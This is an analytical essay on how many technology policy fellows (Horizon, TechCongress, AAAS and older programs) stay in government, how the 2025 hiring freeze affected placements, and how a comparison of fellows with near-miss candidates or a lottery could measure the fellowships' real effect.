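TechCongress publishes a narrower figure. By December 2025, 35 of its 130 fellows (27 percent) had become full-time congressional staff. This is still slightly broader than conversion, which means staying with the same host, because it would also count a fellow who left one senator's office for a job in another.

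TechCongress also gives a broader figure, but defines it in two ways. In a job board listing, it says that over two-thirds of fellows stay in the public sector. In an account of two conferences it attended in 2025, it says that two-thirds of alumni work in "public sector and social impact spaces", which presumably includes nonprofits. If the second definition is right, fewer than two-thirds work in government.

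All these figures seem to describe what fellows did soon after the fellowship. Sarah Schacht, who collected data while at Georgetown's Beeck Center, studied later employment among participants in three older programs that bring technologists into government: Code for America, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and Fuse Corps. Of 438 people who took part between 2011 and 2019, only 76 were still working in government two jobs later, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. The rate was slightly higher for the Presidential Innovation Fellows than for the other two programs, at 20 percent.

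| Program | Share who stayed | What counts as staying |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, July 2025 | More than 90% | A full-time job in policy or government |
| Horizon, July 2025 | 100% | The same, or a graduate program |
| TechCongress, December 2025 | 27% | A full-time job on congressional staff |
| TechCongress, undated | Over 67% | The public sector, perhaps including nonprofits |
| Three older programs, 2011 to 2019 | 17% | A government job, two jobs after the fellowship |

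The top and bottom rows suggest that a figure for the first job can look much better than one for the third, but they aren't directly comparable. Schacht counted only government jobs and relied on sources such as LinkedIn, and a surprising number of former fellows could not be found online. Horizon's earliest fellows started work around 2022, so many have probably changed jobs at least once since their fellowships. Horizon could now publish a longer-term figure for them.

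Schacht's explanations for the low share are relevant to today's fellows. The older programs advertised themselves as a "tour of duty", so they may have attracted people who wanted a break from industry. Fellows who wanted to stay began looking for jobs too late. They should have started six to eight months before their fellowships ended. For a TechCongress fellow whose year ends in December, that means starting between late April and late June, only a few months after settling into an office.

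### Fellows who want to stay in Congress

TechCongress also began as a tour of duty. Travis Moore describes the early idea as bringing technologists in to work on hard problems and then sending them back to industry. Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a profile by one of TechCongress's funders, explains that Moore changed his mind because he came to think fellows become much more useful the longer they stay. In his illustration, a fellow who produces one unit of value in the first year produces three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth.

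Taken literally, this means a person who stays for four years is worth 40 times as much as one who leaves after the first. Moore didn't measure this, and the true ratio is surely lower. But if he is roughly right, the 27 percent who become staff account for most of what TechCongress achieves in Congress, and its retention matters much more than its matching rate.

Moore estimated in 2023 that of every 100 fellows, about 67 would like to stay in Congress but fewer than 33 do, at least 34 leave reluctantly, and the other 33 or so leave by choice. TechCongress counted 27 percent two years later, which fits this estimate reasonably well.

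Two-thirds of fellows want to stay in Congress, and two-thirds, not necessarily the same people, remain in public or nonprofit work. If 67 of every 100 fellows remain in public or nonprofit work, including around 30 in Congress, then more than 35 are in agencies, state governments, nonprofits and similar places. That group probably includes many who wanted to stay in Congress but couldn't.

Moore didn't say how he knew what fellows wanted. Telling a fellowship's staff that you want to stay is easier than accepting a particular job at a congressional salary, so some of the 34 may have turned down an offer.

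TechCongress named the five members of the 2025 class who became staff:

| Former fellow | New employer | Title | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Sandagata | Senator Cynthia Lummis (R) | Policy advisor | AI, export controls, data center permits |
| Dhruv Kathuria | Representative Jan Schakowsky (D) | Legislative assistant | Labor, trade, emerging technology |
| Ilona Bodnar | Senate Homeland Security Committee | Technical policy advisor | AI, quantum technology, cybersecurity |
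| Joshua Chavez | Representative John McGuire (R) | Legislative assistant | Defense technology, cybersecurity, trade |
| Rahul Hebbar | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Professional staff member | Technology export controls, internet freedom |

Five out of 14 is 36 percent, which is better than TechCongress's average, though one person more or fewer would change it by seven points. Two of the five will have to find new posts about a year after becoming staff, because Lummis and Schakowsky are retiring from Congress in January 2027. TechCongress's total of 35 counts everyone who ever made the move, whether or not they still work in Congress.

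Moore also estimated that Congress would need about 60 technologists on staff to have one present whenever members discuss policy, and TechCongress aimed to help it reach that number by 2026. Siegel Family Endowment put the number at just under 30 in the fall of 2023, though it isn't clear whether that covered every technologist on staff or mainly TechCongress's alumni. Nobody appears to have published a count for 2026. TechCongress's alumni can't have filled 60 posts by themselves, because at five new staff members a year, and with none of the 35 leaving, they would need until about 2030.

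### Results for senior fellows

No program publishes placement or retention results by seniority. Horizon can't yet do so for its senior level, because the first senior fellows won't start work until 2027. Its existing figures combine recent graduates in six-month think tank posts with people who had ten years in industry.

TechCongress could easily report them, since it has run separate early-career and mid-career programs for years. Its list of the five new staff members from 2025 doesn't include which program each came from, but an outsider could find out by matching the names to earlier announcements, and could do the same for previous classes.

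Retention may differ between junior and senior fellows. Two of the five new jobs are as legislative assistants, a fairly junior post that often pays less than TechCongress's senior stipend. A 27-year-old may see such a job as a promotion, but an engineer with fifteen years of experience and a mortgage may not. But a committee hiring a professional staff member may want that engineer. Senior fellows may also have given up more to come to Washington and so be more determined to stay.

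### Agency posts after the 2025 cuts

It became harder to build a career in federal agencies in 2025. The Trump administration froze hiring that January, and the freeze has no end date. Zhang (2026) reports that at the agencies that oversee science, new employees made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce over the year, while 7 to 30 percent left.

AAAS's class sizes are the best indication of what this did to fellowships. AAAS's *Program History* puts the 2024–25 class at 281 fellows. Its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives 148 for the next class, of whom 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress. This looks like a fall of 47 percent in one year. Some of that may be due to how AAAS counts, because many fellows stay for a second year and AAAS doesn't say whether the 281 included them. Class sizes also shift in the first few months as security clearances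 come through.

Still, Rashada Alexander, who directs the AAAS fellowships, wrote in a newsletter from AAAS (2025) that the changes in government were affecting current fellows, the incoming class and alumni. AAAS has since started a pilot that places scientists in companies, nonprofits and think tanks, with six people in its first year. It has also kept placing AI specialists in Congress, again with six in the 2025–26 class. AAAS names itself, the Moore Foundation and scientific societies as sponsors of the class as a whole. It names no AI companies, but its list is incomplete.

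Horizon hasn't published how many fellows it sends to agencies each year, so outsiders can't tell whether that number fell. Its 2026 class was the largest yet and nearly all the fellows found posts, but more of those posts may have been in Congress or think tanks. In 2025, the examples of past hosts in its calls for applicants included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and an Energy Department office for emerging technology. In 2026, Horizon listed the Commerce and State departments and DARPA instead. The change may mean nothing, since these are only examples.

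A hiring freeze needn't stop a placement if a nonprofit pays the fellow, because the fellow doesn't take up a federal salary. An office that has lost a fifth of its people may especially welcome free help, provided it still has someone to supervise the fellow. The freeze does more damage after the fellowship, when the office wants to hire the fellow and can't.

Fellows can later lose the government jobs they were placed in. In 2025 the administration closed the Presidential Management Fellows program, which had long brought people with graduate degrees into agencies, and let many of its fellows go. Sydney Smith, who had joined the Forest Service as an accountant, told Fortune that many of them were shocked because they had arrived with ideas for making government more efficient (*Young people say they feel crushed*, 2025). A Horizon fellow who took an agency job in 2024 and lost it in 2025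 may still appear in Horizon's figures as having moved into government.

### What Founders Pledge found

Founders Pledge, a charity that recommends Horizon to donors, seems to have published the only outside evaluation of it. It interviewed several current and former fellows and several other people in US policy. By then Horizon had placed all of its fellows, just over 50 people, and everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service.

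Everyone interviewed praised Horizon's ability to get fellows good placements. The fellows all said Horizon had "meaningfully impacted" their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Founders Pledge nevertheless concluded that it was too early to judge confidently how the fellowship had affected careers.

That caution was right. Founders Pledge doesn't say how many people it interviewed or who chose them, and it reports no interviews with applicants Horizon rejected. The fellows' answers are the most useful part because they at least address whether Horizon changed anything. But a fellow who would have taken a policy job anyway, a year later and at lower pay, could honestly have given the same answer. People also tend to speak well of an organization that has paid their salary and introduced them to their next employer.

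The evaluation contains little evidence about whether fellows improved policy. The other interviewees vouched for the quality of the placements, but Founders Pledge doesn't report asking what offices did differently because a fellow was there.

### Why high rates don't show impact

Horizon selects people who are interested in technology policy, and most of them have to be willing to move to Washington. Many would have entered the field anyway. If 90 of every 100 alumni work in policy, but 60 would have done so without the fellowship, Horizon has changed the careers of 30. The actual number can't be determined from Horizon's published figures.

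Moore's evidence for TechCongress's influence on Congress has the same gap. He pointed out in 2023 that the Senate Judiciary Committee had held four hearings on technology in the two years before Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018, and had already held eleven in the current Congress. He credited technologists in congressional offices with lawmakers' interest in AI. But ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier, and the committee would surely have held hearings on AI without TechCongress.

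*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), a study by Harvard researchers, shows a better way to study fellows' careers. It covers 17 classes of applicants to four American fellowships: the Presidential Management Fellows, Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project. It compares fellows with finalists, who reached the last stage but didn't receive an offer or a placement. The researchers used public professional profiles to trace 2,141 people over as many as 19 years, from ten years before they applied to nine years after.

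They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose that 20 percent of both groups worked in government before applying, and that afterward 80 percent of fellows and 50 percent of finalists did. Fellows gained 60 percentage points and finalists gained 30, so the estimated effect of the fellowship is the difference, 30 points. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as a stronger interest in public service among fellows.

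As in the invented example, the real study found that fellows were more likely than finalists to hold a government job, by 30 percentage points in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years from the start of the fellowship. Finalists were more likely to be in universities, consulting, law or private companies. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the problem is access rather than motivation, and Moore and Remco Zwetsloot say something similar about technologists.

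This is encouraging for placement fellowships in general. But 57 percent of the finalists also worked in government at some point in the following years, so a program that counted only its successful alumni would have claimed far too much credit.

The 30-point effect may not apply to Horizon and TechCongress. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a summary from the same Harvard group, presents the result as evidence about early-career professionals. Some of the four programs also let an agency hire a fellow directly at the end, which made staying easy. A Horizon fellow's salary stops when the fellowship does, and to keep the fellow, the host has to find money and perhaps a vacancy. This difference would make the effect smaller. But the effect could also be larger, because a mid-career engineer with no contacts in Washington may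 have very little chance of getting a policy job there without a fellowship.

However, the method can't remove differences that appeared only during selection. If some finalists missed out because agencies interviewed them and weren't impressed, those agencies might not have hired them later either, and the resulting gap would look like an effect of the fellowship.

### A study of AI fellows

Horizon and TechCongress could run the same comparison on people who narrowly missed selection. Each would spend five years following the people it accepted and the candidates it rated just below the cutoff. The researchers should record whether each person is "in policy" and how many months they spent in Congress, an agency, a think tank and an AI company, so that readers can apply their own definition of success. They should also follow the candidates who turned down an offer, and report how many people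 they lost track of.

One class would be too small for a reliable comparison of fellows with near misses. If 90 percent of Horizon's 35 fellows and 70 percent of 35 near misses were working in policy a year later, the 20-point gap would barely exceed its margin of error of about 18 points. With all 115 or so fellows whom Horizon had selected by early 2026, and as many near misses, the margin would fall to about ten points. Senior fellows are the hardest to study because there are so few of them. TechCongress had seven in 2026, and a group that size would have a margin of around 40 points, so the two programs would have to combine several years of results.

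A lottery would give cleaner evidence. Reviewers often can't separate the last few candidates on merit, so a program could draw names for its final three or four places. Over several years, the winners and losers would differ only by luck. A senior engineer would probably rather hear that a draw decided the matter than hear nothing, though the programs might worry about saying so.

None of this needs to be expensive. The Harvard researchers worked from public profiles and the programs' lists of applicants. Horizon already scores its candidates on a work test and interviews, and in January 2026 it was hiring someone to survey fellows, mentors and hiring managers and to support "impact assessments". Horizon would mainly need to start keeping in touch with the people it rejects.
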